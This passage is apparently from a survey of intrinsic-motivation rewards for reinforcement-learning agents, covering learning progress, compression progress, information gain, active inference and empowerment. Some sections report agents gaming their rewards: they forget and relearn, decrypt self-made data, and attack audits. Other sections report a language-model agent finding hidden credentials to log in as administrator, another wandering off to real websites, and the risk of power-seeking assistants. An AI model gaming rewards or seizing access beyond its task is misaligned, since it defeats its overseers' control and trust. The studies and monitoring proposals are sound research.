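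### Robots that track progress by region

A way to detect progress that takes less computation is to check whether the agent's recent errors are smaller than its earlier ones. If this is done carelessly, it rewards the agent for merely changing what it observes. For example, a robot that turns from a television to a blank wall will make smaller errors even though it has learned nothing.

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner avoided this in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007) by dividing the robot's possible situations into regions. Each region has its own predictor and record of errors. Once a region contains enough examples, it splits into two regions of more similar examples. The robot estimates the reward for an action from the recent fall in average error in that action's region. If the error has stayed at 0.9 in one region and at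 0.1 in another, but has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5 in a third, the robot will usually choose an action in the third, though it sometimes acts at random to check on the others.

They tested this on a robot dog on a play mat with toys. The robot began with random movements, then concentrated on one kind of movement at a time, and later focused on which objects responded to which movements. Nobody had programmed this order. However, the robot had only simple sensors and a handful of possible movements, and dividing raw camera images into useful regions is much harder.

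### Learning progress with neural networks

Learning Progress Monitoring, the method that Hou and colleagues propose, replaces the regions with a second neural network. The first network predicts the next observation. The second looks at the current observation and action, and predicts how large an error the previous version of the first network would have made. The reward is

r = (predicted error of the previous version) − (actual error of the current version),

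with both errors on a logarithmic scale. For static, the second network learns to expect a large error, the current version makes an equally large one, and the two cancel.

The designers use the expected error instead of rerunning the previous version of the model. They show that a single old model can happen to do well on an observation, which would make the reward negative even though the agent has learned something. They also prove that the reward is at least a constant times the information gain and that, under a further technical condition, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. Both results assume normally distributed noise and an idealized learner. Because the first result is only a lower bound, the reward could also be large when the agent gains little information.

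In a test with images of handwritten digits, a 0 always led to the same 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for learning progress fell to zero for both digits after about 150 training steps, while the aleatoric method's reward took about 400. In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, agents rewarded for learning progress had the best results of any method when there was noise. They reached an average of 1,434 places when one wall showed static and 1,340 when one of the actions brought up random photographs. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered states did slightly better.

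The same trade-off is clearer with the hill-climbing car. Without noise, Learning Progress Monitoring visited 76.5% of the cells, well behind ensemble disagreement, but with noise it visited 67.0%, more than any other method. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent also received the game's score, it began to earn points within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed more than 40 million. The curiosity reward from Learning Progress Monitoring had been fading but jumped when the agent entered a part of the game it had not seen before.

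Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from the total fall in error over every transition the agent has ever visited. Calculating this at each step would be far too slow, but most of it cancels over a whole training run. Each transition joins the history when the agent visits it. From then on, each later error appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. The reward for a visit is therefore

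r = (error at the visit) − (error the fully trained model would still make).

The agent can't know the second term in advance, so another network, the critic, estimates it from the errors that the world model makes just after each update. Once the critic is accurate, the agent gets no reward on average from the random lamp, as with the aleatoric reward. For the reliable lamp the second term is zero, so the agent gets the same reward as it would for plain prediction error. If the critic's estimate for some noisy place is too low, the agent keeps going there, which gives the critic the data to correct the estimate.

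Bhaskara and Wang tested this in a 30 × 30 grid whose left half was predictable and whose right half was pure noise, with the agent starting on the boundary. Late in training, their agent spent about 70% of its steps in the predictable half. An agent that knew the true noise level spent about 95% of its steps there, and one that sought surprise spent none. The critic is good enough for this grid, but the grid is an easy test because its halves differ so sharply. Where the model improves slowly, its error just after an update is nearly as large as before, so the critic may mistake a difficult pattern for noise.

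### Forgetting and relearning

An agent rewarded for improvement might make itself worse so that it can improve again. Whether this works depends on how the designer adds up the reward. Let E₀, E₁, …, E_T be the model's average error on a fixed set of test data after each round of training. If the agent earns every fall and pays for every rise, its total is

(E₀ − E₁) + (E₁ − E₂) + … + (E_{T−1} − E_T) = E₀ − E_T.

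The sum telescopes, meaning that all the errors between the first and last cancel. If a model goes from 3 bits of error to 5 and back to 3, the agent loses 2 and then gains 2. With a discount factor below 1, it ends with a small net loss because the loss comes before the gain. If the designer rewards drops in error but ignores rises, the agent gains 2 bits each time it repeats the cycle, without limit.

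Mittal and Gupta build their method on this sum. They measure progress on a "sealed audit", test data that the agent cannot choose, change or train on. If the audit is exact, the total reward equals the true improvement. If a finite sample of test data introduces an error of at most Δ for any model the agent could reach, the total reward overstates the improvement by at most 2Δ, however long the agent runs, because only the errors in the first and last measurements affect the total. They proved these results in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

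They then broke each assumption in turn, using computer-generated puzzles in which a model has to transform coloured grids:

- **Only gains counted.** An agent cycling between two states of its model collected a reward of 1.42, while the model had become slightly worse.
- **Progress scored on data the agent selected.** The reward came to about 29 or 30, against a true improvement of about 0.73, an overstatement of roughly 40 times.
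- **Training on the audit.** With an audit of 24 examples, the model appeared to improve by 2.39 and actually got worse by 1.50.
- **Too much feedback.** An attacker who saw only the scores from a 200-example audit, but saw 8,000 of them, overstated the improvement by 3.24, against a calculated limit of 1.64. Rounding the scores stopped the attack, and so did a much larger audit.

The sealed audit works better as protection against cheating than as a guide to what to study. In one experiment, a quarter of the puzzle families were pure noise. An agent rewarded for progress on the audit spent 21.9% of its training on them, only slightly less than the 25% expected from random choice, while an agent rewarded for prediction error spent 50.4%. Final accuracy was 38.7% with the audit, 37.6% with random choice and 33.8% with prediction error.

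Schmidhuber's compression progress counts losses as well as gains, but it does not telescope in the same way, because the history keeps growing. If we ignore discounting and start from an empty history, the agent's lifetime total works out as

(bits each observation cost when it arrived) − (bits the final compressor needs for the whole history).

Suppose an agent has seen a lamp light ten times and knows that it always does. If the agent forgets this rule, it again needs 10 bits to encode those observations, so it loses 10 bits of reward. It then presses the button once more and relearns the rule, which saves 11 bits. The agent has made a net gain of 1 bit by being surprised at something it used to know. Bhaskara and Wang's reward has the same weakness, because an agent that returns to a transition it has forgotten receives the full error again.

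The lifetime total is largest when data look random at first and later turn out to be simple. An agent could search for such data in nature, as a scientist does, or manufacture them.

### The encrypted-data objection

*Singularity Summit*, a page by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, records that Schmidhuber spoke about compression progress at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a 2016 talk, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls that Schmidhuber had offered compression as the only goal an advanced AI would need, since it would lead to science and art. Yudkowsky objected from the audience that a device that encrypts streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key would score far higher than science and art.

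Suppose the device encrypts a million 1s with a 256-bit key. Without the key, the result looks like noise, and the agent needs a million bits to store it. When the device reveals the key, the agent can replace the encrypted file with the key, a decryption program of perhaps 5,000 bits, and the instruction "a million 1s". This saves more than 990,000 bits, though the agent has learned only a randomly chosen 256-bit number about the world. The device can then repeat the process with a new key.

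The protection against static does not prevent this trick. An encrypted file is noise to the agent only until the key appears, after which it is highly regular. The agent does not have to forget anything or falsify its observations. The compression is real, so the trick exploits the difference between saving bits and learning something worthwhile.

Looks credits a similar objection to Steve Rayhawk. In Rayhawk's version, the data come from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that stretches a short random "seed" into a long sequence that appears random. The agent later looks up the seed. Looks then shows that the reward depends on how the agent counts costs.

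If only the length of the compression program matters, the seed has no value to the agent, because the agent can already describe the sequence with a short program that tries every possible seed until one matches the beginning of the data. That program might run for longer than the age of the universe, but this measure ignores running time. Schmidhuber has also proposed a measure in which halving the running time counts as much as shortening the program by one bit. Under that measure, Looks estimates that the seed saves at most a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of its length.

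So an agent with unlimited computing power would gain little or nothing from the trick. But Schmidhuber designed compression progress for agents with limited computing power, which cannot try every seed, so the objection still applies to them. Looks proposes weighting data differently, with zero for pseudorandom sequences and more for things like books and human faces. He concedes that this is less elegant. It also requires somebody to decide in advance what is worth understanding, which the original principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

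The best defence in Schmidhuber's own writing is that he also presented curiosity as an aid to other goals. *Driven by Compression Progress* says that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set from outside, and recommends a built-in curiosity drive because it saves computation when outside rewards are rare. An agent with such a problem to solve would have a reason to stop decrypting files if the reward for the task were large enough. The paper also openly sets aside the possibility that curiosity might do harm. This defence works for curiosity as a training aid, but not for the proposal Yudkowsky criticised, in which compression was the only goal.

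A sealed audit would block the trick more directly. Decrypting a file that the agent's own device had produced would not improve its predictions on test data chosen beforehand, so the agent would earn no reward for it. But the audit, like Looks's weights, leaves the designers to decide what is worth knowing. It also limits the total reward to what the model can still learn about that data, so an agent that had learned it all would earn nothing more.

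## Rewarding information about the world

Compression progress measures how much shorter an agent's description of its data becomes, so an agent can save a million bits by decrypting a file and learn almost nothing. Information gain, also called Bayesian surprise, instead measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about which hypothesis M is true.

An agent choosing an action does not yet know what it will observe, so it has to average over the possible observations x:

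EIG(a) = Σₓ p(x | a) D(p(M | x, a) ‖ p(M)).

This is the expected information gain of action a. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) traces the measure to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley, who wanted to measure how much information an experiment provides.

Expected information gain is also the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. Writing the logarithm in the KL divergence as a difference gives

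EIG(a) = Σₓ p(x | a) Σ_M p(M | x, a) log₂ p(M | x, a) − Σ_M [Σₓ p(x | a) p(M | x, a)] log₂ p(M).

The part before the minus sign is the average entropy after the observation, with its sign reversed. The square bracket equals p(M), because averaging the possible posteriors gives back the prior. Therefore

EIG(a) = H(M) − (average entropy of M after the observation).

The reduction in entropy and the KL divergence are equal on average, but they can differ for a single observation. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a coin is fair and gives the other 10% to its being two-headed. If the coin lands heads, the agent becomes less certain, so its entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.68 bits, but the KL divergence is still positive, at 0.04 bits. If the coin lands tails, the entropy falls by 0.47 bits and the KL divergence is 0.15 bits. Weighted by the probabilities of heads and tails, both measures average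 0.09 bits.

### Why the total has a limit

Let Hₜ be the entropy that the agent expects to have left after t observations. The expected gain at step t is H_{t−1} − Hₜ. Like progress on a fixed audit, these gains telescope, so the expected total over T steps is H₀ − H_T.

This total is the mutual information between the world and the agent's history, or the average number of bits the history reveals about which hypothesis is true. If the agent can list its hypotheses, H_T cannot be negative, so the expected total cannot exceed H₀, the entropy of the prior. An agent with eight equally likely hypotheses can expect to gain at most 3 bits in its lifetime. The same limit applies to a knowledge-seeking agent, an idealized agent whose only utility is this kind of information.

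The limit applies to the average gain under the agent's own beliefs, so a particular outcome can exceed it. An agent that is 99% sure of one of two hypotheses has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, but it earns 6.6 bits if it discovers that the other is true. Total gains can also exceed the limit when beliefs swing back and forth. *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) simulated an agent learning the probabilities of three outcomes from 1,000 samples. The sum of its gains rose steadily, while the KL divergence between its current beliefs and its prior went up and down, because the agent also earned reward for samples that moved it back towards the prior. It could not have planned to collect this extra reward, since a Bayesian agent never expects its beliefs to move in a particular direction.

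Because expected gains add up, an agent can plan for them. Sun and colleagues define the value of an action as its expected gain plus the expected value of the best continuation, so an agent may walk down a corridor it knows perfectly to reach an unexplored room. The calculation is exact but requires a lot of computation. With four actions and four possible observations at each step, looking ten steps ahead means considering about a trillion sequences.

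### A coin of unknown bias

The prior determines the limit. The trick coin, with two heads or two tails, can provide only 1 bit. Suppose instead that a coin's chance of heads could be any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely. Before the first toss, the agent gives heads a probability of 1/2, so its prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. If it knew the bias, its remaining uncertainty about the toss would average 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits. The expected information from the first toss is the difference, about 0.28 bits.

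The second toss gives the agent 0.20 bits and the hundredth about 0.007, but the total it can learn about the coin has no upper limit. The total is about 2.7 bits after 100 tosses, 6.0 after 10,000 and 9.4 after a million. It grows as half the logarithm of the number of tosses, so each further bit takes four times as many tosses in total.

This is consistent with the proof because an exact bias has infinitely many digits, and the tosses keep revealing more of them. If the agent considered only 1,000 equally likely biases, it could expect to gain at most 10 bits. The total can still be finite when there are infinitely many hypotheses. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes an alarm that has a 1/2 probability of never ringing. Otherwise it rings after some delay, with each delay half as probable as the one before. The agent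 has infinitely many hypotheses, but their entropy is exactly 2 bits.

Richer models give an agent more to learn. In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby show that for a model with a fixed number K of unknown parameters, the information an agent can learn from N observations is roughly (K/2) log N. For models with infinitely many parameters, such as an unknown smooth curve, it can grow much faster, as a power of N.

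Caron and colleagues prove that the gain from each new observation fades to zero if the prior does not exclude the truth and the data can distinguish the truth from the alternatives. As the bonus fades, the value the agent assigns to each policy approaches the value it would assign without the bonus. This may take a long time. In one version of their result, for functions with little smoothness, halving the guaranteed bound on the gain takes 16 times as much data with two variables and 4,096 times as much with ten.

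### Fixed laws and changing states

So far the agent has been learning about something fixed, such as the bias of a coin. A world model may also track hidden states that change, such as how a die has just landed. This is how the fair die described by Belikov keeps producing reward. The agent earns log 6, or 2.58 bits, from each throw, and 258 bits from a hundred throws. The gains still add up correctly, but each throw adds a new fact to learn, so the limit also rises by 2.58 bits. If only the die's fixed probabilities count, an agent that already knows the die is fair earns nothing.

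Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) point out in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* that when an agent observes its surroundings perfectly, the information it gains about their states equals the entropy of its predictions, which is its average surprisal. Rewarding this information therefore still draws the agent to unpredictable noise, as in the noisy TV problem. Furutanpey and Dustdar reward only information about the fixed laws of the environment.

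Rewarding an agent only for learning laws has a drawback, because much useful curiosity is about states. Someone searching for lost keys wants to know where they are, not to discover a law. Under this reward, an agent that already understands doors and rooms in general has no reason to look behind a particular door.

### Estimating the gain with neural networks

A neural network may have thousands of weights, and an exact posterior over all of them is usually out of reach. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, use a Bayesian neural network as the world model. For each weight, it stores the mean and width of a bell curve instead of a single number, and narrower curves mean more certainty. A method called variational inference fits these curves to the data as an approximation to the true posterior. After each action, the algorithm calculates how the new observation would shift the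 curves, and adds the shift to the task's reward r:

r′ = r + η D(q_new ‖ q_old),

where q_old and q_new are the curves before and after, and η sets the strength of curiosity. The same shift counts for more if the model was confident. If the mean of one weight moves by 0.1 and the width stays the same, the gain is 0.007 bits for a curve with a standard deviation of 1, and 0.72 bits for one with a standard deviation of 0.1.

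Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME, which rewards agents for gaining information about their environment, on simulated machines that otherwise earned a reward only on success. A car had to escape from a valley, a cart had to swing a pole upright, and a running robot had to move more than five units forward. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never succeeded, and agents given a bonus for prediction error also did badly. Agents using VIME reached the goal in most cases. A wide range of values worked well for η, the weight on the information reward, but when it was too high, the drive for information competed with the outside reward and the car explored at the expense of its task.

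The reward is closely related to compression progress. If the approximation to the posterior is perfect, compression progress on the agent's history equals the same KL divergence with the old and new beliefs swapped. Houthooft and colleagues found no significant difference between the two divergences in their experiments, and they attribute this to the divergences being nearly equal when beliefs change little.

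In practice, VIME divides each information gain by a typical recent gain. This keeps the bonus at a useful size but weakens the guarantee that curiosity fades as the agent learns. Houthooft and colleagues argue that curiosity still fades, because the gains stop varying once the model has learned everything.

VIME can calculate a gain only after the observation arrives, which is inconvenient for an agent that plans ahead. An ensemble of world models can estimate it beforehand if the designer treats each network as a hypothesis. As Caron and colleagues show, the expected information gain is then the amount by which the networks disagree:

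EIG(a) ≈ H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction).

Suppose there are two networks, and both give the random lamp a probability of 1/2 of lighting. Their average prediction and each individual prediction all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the reward, which is the difference, is zero. For a button that the agent has hardly tried, one network predicts that a lamp will light with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Their average is again 1/2, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each prediction alone has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the reward is 0.53 bits. The agent can also use the networks to simulate several steps ahead and head for places where their predictions disagree.

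A few networks are a crude substitute for a posterior. They may disagree about random pictures that none of them has seen, which is a likely reason the ensemble got trapped in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' version of Super Mario Bros. They may also agree and still be wrong. Furutanpey and Dustdar measured disagreement of only about 0.0000001 in an ensemble that predicted future rewards, because its members had learned from shared targets and become similar. They based the reward on a count of past visits instead.

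### Letting a sequence model do the learning

Some sequence models can learn in context, meaning that they use a series of examples to adjust their predictions for the next one without any change to their weights. If such a model could supply a curiosity reward, an agent would not need to retrain a world model after every observation.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, trained sequence models on many simulated environments, froze them, and used their predictions to reward a separate policy. One of their rewards measures how much an observation helps the model predict all later observations. The model predicts them twice, once with the observation visible and once with it masked, and the reward is the total increase in the log probabilities it assigns to them when the observation is visible.

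They prove that no reward calculated from a finite number of the model's predictions can equal the expected information gain on average in every environment. The masking reward fails because an observation can help with prediction without revealing anything about fixed laws. For example, a robot that sees it is in the kitchen can predict that its next view will also show the kitchen, but it has learned nothing about how the house works.

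The problem disappears if each outcome depends only on the action and the hidden facts, not on the current state. The agent's actions then cannot change the conditions for its next trial, as in a series of separate laboratory experiments. In this case, the masking reward is never higher on average than the true information gain, and it approaches the true value as the series gets longer. It starts too low because later observations may repeat information from an earlier one, so masking the earlier one loses little. Learning progress, measured as the improvement in predicting an observation after learning from it, is never too low on average, and its error disappears only as the information gain itself does.

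The experiments met this condition:

- **An unknown surface.** The policy chose where to measure a mathematical function, and some squares of a checkerboard gave noisy readings. Policies trained on masking or learning progress did as well as one trained directly on the final test. A policy trained on surprisal sought out the noisy squares and did worse than random choice.
- **Mastermind.** The policy had to discover a secret code of coloured pegs. Without noise, all the rewards worked about equally well. In another version, pegs of one colour changed at random before the game scored the guess. Surprisal then did worse than random choice again, while the other two rewards still worked.
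- **Alchemy.** The policy chose stones and potions to discover rules for transforming the stones. When one kind of stone gave random results, surprisal again did worse than random choice, and masking did best.

These results support in-context curiosity for choosing experiments, but not for an agent that moves around and changes its surroundings. Even for experiments, the model may become less reliable as the policy improves, because it was trained on data from random actions, whereas a good policy collects unusual and informative data. Elmoznino and colleagues also warn that large language models are often poorly calibrated, so their predictions may not match those of a Bayesian learner.

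### Active inference and the dark room

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, derives curiosity from the avoidance of surprise. It describes living things as minimizing free energy, an upper limit on the surprisal of what they observe. To choose a policy, an agent minimizes the free energy it expects in the future. *Mind Dreamer* (2026) gives a compact formula for this:

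G = −(epistemic value) − (pragmatic value).

The epistemic value is the expected information gain about hidden states. The pragmatic value is the average of log p(o) over the observations o that the agent expects. The distribution p expresses the agent's preferences as probabilities, so a preferred observation has a high p(o).

Suppose an agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to warmth and 0.1 to cold. If it stays in a warm room, it learns nothing, and G = −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits. If it opens an unfamiliar door, it is equally likely to find warmth or cold, and it learns 1 bit about the building. The pragmatic value of opening the door is −1.74 bits, so G = −1 + 1.74 = 0.74 bits. The agent chooses the lower G, so it stays where it is. With a milder preference of 0.7 for warmth, G is 0.51 bits for staying and 0.13 bits for opening the door, so the agent opens it.

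The formula thus gives one bit of information the same weight as one bit of preference. *Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) makes this weight adjustable, and warns that too little curiosity leads to short-sighted choices and too much harms performance on the task.

Including an epistemic term does not guarantee curious behaviour. Researchers often use linear-Gaussian models, in which the world changes in proportion to its current state and all noise follows fixed bell curves. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) explains that the epistemic value in these models is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect the choice. It can matter if the noise depends on the state, for example if the agent sees better from some places than from others. Even then, in one of the paper's examples, the agent's preferences for going elsewhere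 outweighed the attraction of an informative cue, by 6.5 bits to 2.5.

The best-known objection to the theory is the dark-room problem. If living things avoid surprise, they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing in it will surprise them, but animals do not do this. Furutanpey and Dustdar report Friston and colleagues' reply that an animal's body gives it prior expectations, such as being fed. If starvation has a probability of 0.01 under these expectations, each moment of starving in the dark has a surprisal of 6.6 bits.

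The reply explains why a hungry animal leaves the room, but only by changing what counts as surprise. An animal that has sat in the dark for days can predict its hunger. Hunger is surprising only relative to a distribution that describes what the animal needs. That distribution encodes preferences, so it plays the same role as a reward function in reinforcement learning, and without it, avoiding surprise would not be enough to make the animal leave. Epistemic value gives the animal another reason to leave, but only while there is something outside to learn.

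Furutanpey and Dustdar remove the preferences and reward information about fixed laws, minus a penalty for randomness:

U = (expected information gain) − λ × (entropy that would remain if the agent knew the laws).

Their practical version relaxes the penalty when a noisy step leads towards something the agent has yet to learn. With λ = 0.5, the agent earns 1 bit for the first toss of the trick coin and nothing for later tosses, but loses half a bit on every toss of a coin it knows to be fair. Such an agent explores for as long as it can learn, then settles wherever its surroundings are most predictable, which may still be the dark room.

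## Rewarding control: empowerment and skill discovery

An agent in a completely dark room can act, but nothing it does changes what it sees. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed a reward for being in the opposite position. They define an agent's empowerment as the most information that its next n actions can carry into what its sensors register afterwards:

E = max I(A; X).

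Here A is the sequence of actions, X is the observation n steps later, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions at random. I is the mutual information:

I(A; X) = H(X) − H(X | A).

H(X) is the entropy of the observation, and H(X | A) is the average entropy left for someone who knows the actions. Empowerment is therefore high when the agent can reliably bring about many different observations.

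A switch that turns a lamp on or off gives an agent 1 bit of empowerment. If the lamp does the opposite of the switch's setting one time in ten, the switch gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the lamp lights at random whatever the agent does, the switch gives 0 bits.

### Counting the places an agent can reach

In a deterministic world, H(X | A) is zero, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. Suppose an agent on a grid can move in four directions or stay put. In the open, one step can leave it in any of 5 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls, so it can reach only 3 cells and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. In the open, it can reach 13 cells with two steps, which gives 3.70 bits.

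*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, by the same three researchers, adds a box to the grid. After five steps in the open, an agent can be in any of 61 cells, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. An immovable box blocks some paths and lowers this to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the outcome now includes the box's position. This gain disappears if the agent's sensors do not detect the box.

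Television static gives no reward to an agent rewarded for empowerment, because the agent's actions don't affect it. Neither does a remote control that brings up a random picture. But a remote that reliably selects any one of 100 familiar channels gives the agent log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. The agent can collect this reward at every step while it holds the remote, without learning anything.

### What an empowered agent does

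An exact calculation has to go through every sequence of actions, and ten steps with five actions make almost ten million sequences. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the calculation with a neural network called a decoder. The decoder looks at the state s where the agent started and the state s′ where it finished, and guesses which actions it took. Mutual information is symmetric, so

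I(A; s′) = H(A) − H(A | s′) ≥ H(A) + average of log q(A | s, s′),

where q is the probability that the decoder gives to the actions the agent really took. A poor decoder makes the estimate too low, and a perfect one makes it exact. The algorithm alternates between training the decoder and shifting the choice of actions towards those the decoder can identify.

In the corner of the grid, staying put and the two blocked moves all leave the agent where it was. If it tries all five actions equally often, the decoder cannot distinguish these three actions, and the mutual information is only 1.37 bits. Mohamed and Rezende show that the best distribution makes the outcomes, rather than the actions, equally likely. Giving the two open moves a probability of 1/3 each and the other three actions 1/9 each raises the mutual information to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

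The agents were given images to look at and no outside reward. At each step, an agent moved towards the neighbouring state with the highest empowerment over the next five steps. In a large room, empowerment was highest at the centre. In a pair of rooms with a locked door, it was highest near the key, and then near the door once the agent had the key. When lava flowed through a maze, the agent built a wall to keep it out, and it also learned to escape from a predator. Being caught by the lava or the predator would have sent the agent to a new starting point, where its earlier actions no longer mattered.

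Such an agent may have little reason to go anywhere if it is left alone in a safe place. Belikov expects that it could stay in a small area with many states to switch between. It also cannot account for anything beyond its planning horizon, so if it plans only five steps ahead, a door six steps away adds nothing to the value of its current position.

### Learning skills that an observer can tell apart

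Skill discovery applies the same idea to whole patterns of behaviour. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, train a single policy that behaves differently depending on a label z, and call each of these behaviours a skill. The algorithm (DIAYN for short) draws a label at random at the start of each episode, and the agent follows that skill throughout. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state and guesses the label. The reward is

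r = log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where q is the probability the discriminator gives to the right label and p is the probability of drawing it. With eight equally likely skills, a certain and correct guess earns the agent 3 bits, and a guess no better than chance earns it nothing. The agent also gets a bonus for acting randomly. This pushes the skills apart, because a skill with a lot of randomness in it stays recognisable only if it keeps well away from the others.

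Without any reward for a task, a simulated two-legged "cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips, and fall over. A simulated ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curved path, though never in a straight line. Some skills happened to solve standard test problems, such as balancing a pole. Eysenbach and colleagues then trained the best skill for a task further on the task's reward, and it learned faster than a policy trained from scratch.

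An agent gets as much reward for falling over as for running if the discriminator recognises both equally well. The reward is also capped at the logarithm of the number of skills, and an agent that has reached the cap gains little by doing anything more ambitious. Skills therefore measure control only crudely. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) compared several estimators on recorded data, and the one based on skills gave its maximum value almost everywhere. Two others were noisy or had virtually no upper limit. The paper's own estimator did better, and adding it as a bonus sped up learning on several robot and maze tasks, even for agents that already used random network distillation.

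### Whether wanting control is wanting to know

Empowerment rewards an agent for what it could do, even if it never does it. An agent that knows its room perfectly still receives 2.32 bits of reward for every step it spends in the open, while an agent rewarded for information gain would receive nothing there. Klyubin and colleagues accept this consequence. If an animal living in the dark could produce a flash its own eyes could see, evolution that selected for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not they were useful. They compare empowerment to social status and money, which also give people more options.

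The best argument for calling empowerment an epistemic drive is that it makes an agent ready to inquire. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, treat it as a measure of preparedness, and stress that it covers an agent's ability to sense its own influence as well as the influence itself. An agent that can produce many outcomes and tell them apart can run many experiments. The action distribution that maximizes the mutual information between actions and outcomes would also be a good way to explore, since it visits every reachable outcome equally often. But Mohamed and Rezende's agents use this distribution only to calculate a state's value, not to choose actions, so they can stay ready to inquire without ever doing so.

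Suppose a telescope can point in 1,000 directions, each with a different view. Steering it gives an astronomer about 10 bits of empowerment, even after the astronomer has memorised every view. A telescope fixed on one patch of sky gives no empowerment, even if a supernova appears there and the astronomer would learn more from it than from the memorised views.

So empowerment is better described as a drive for control. An agent pursuing it may have to learn what its actions do, but only as a means to control, and Viteri and colleagues prove that maximizing empowerment can lead an agent to pass up information. Empowerment also rewards having options and surviving directly, whereas for other goals these may be useful as means.

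A drive for control can look like curiosity to an observer. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated fruit fly with 20 different intrinsic rewards and compared the results with recordings of real flies exploring in darkness. DIAYN, a skill-discovery method, gave the best overall match to the flies' behaviour and brain activity, including activity that predicts which way a fly will turn about 8 to 15 seconds later. Kutscher and colleagues class empowerment and skill discovery as drives for competency, separate from curiosity. The match shows that spontaneous exploration is weak evidence of a desire for information, though it doesn't show that flies pursue DIAYN's objective.

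### Measuring the control of language-model agents

Empowerment can also be used to measure agents trained for something else. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures "effective empowerment", which is how much information an agent's actual actions carry about later states. This is lower than the maximum if the agent overlooks some of its options. The method trains networks to predict later observations with and without knowledge of the action, and takes the difference. It first converts text into lists of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation count as nearly the same.

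In a text version of a grid world, agents told to reason step by step had an effective empowerment of 0.19 bits, compared with 0.01 without reasoning. Models with more empowerment also earned more reward on three of the four kinds of website in WebArena, a web-browsing test (rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94). The fourth kind, shopping, showed no such relation, probably because the hard part was reasoning about prices, not navigating the site.

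Empowerment scores sometimes failed to match task performance. Qwen2.5 scored high on empowerment but did badly on the Reddit tasks, because in 40% of its attempts it left the simulated site for outside ones such as the real Reddit. In a customer-service test where all the models nearly always failed, the smallest model scored highest on empowerment because it invented many invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message. Song and colleagues conclude that the measure tracks what an agent does to its environment, whether or not this helps with the task.

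That could make it useful for monitoring. In a modified shopping site, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could log in as an administrator. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, while typing invalid ones had −0.09 (the estimate can be negative, although true mutual information cannot). A monitor might therefore not need a list of forbidden actions to detect an agent gaining access to something, though the invented commands suggest it would also raise false alarms.

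### Empowering other people

An assistant could maximize a person's empowerment instead of its own. It would not have to work out what the person wants, because having more options helps with most goals. Assistants trained to please people may reduce people's empowerment, which is one reason to try this approach. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, estimates that thousands of potentially disempowering interactions occur each day, although severe cases are a small percentage.

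Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, apply the idea to programming. A programmer typing predictable code has little influence over how the program turns out, so the assistant should write that part and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make. To build the training data, they cut existing code at a random point and keep the longest continuation whose combined probability under a language model stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 and the next three words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, the assistant learns to suggest only the first two, because the third would lower the combined probability to 0.77.

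In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to an untrained version limited to 20 word-pieces per suggestion. It made fewer suggestions per person (about 208, compared with 333), and people accepted a larger share of them (8.1%, compared with 6.2%). Part of the benefit may come from interrupting less, but in tests with a simulated programmer, the method also led to more correct programs than assistants limited to 10 word-pieces. The method is only loosely linked to empowerment, because it measures only how predictable the next words are, which sets an upper limit on their influence. Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to empower itself would be a general power-seeker.

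Empowering one person can take power from another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grid worlds with movable boxes. They counted how often the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant did. Each figure comes from 100 layouts.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal and helps |
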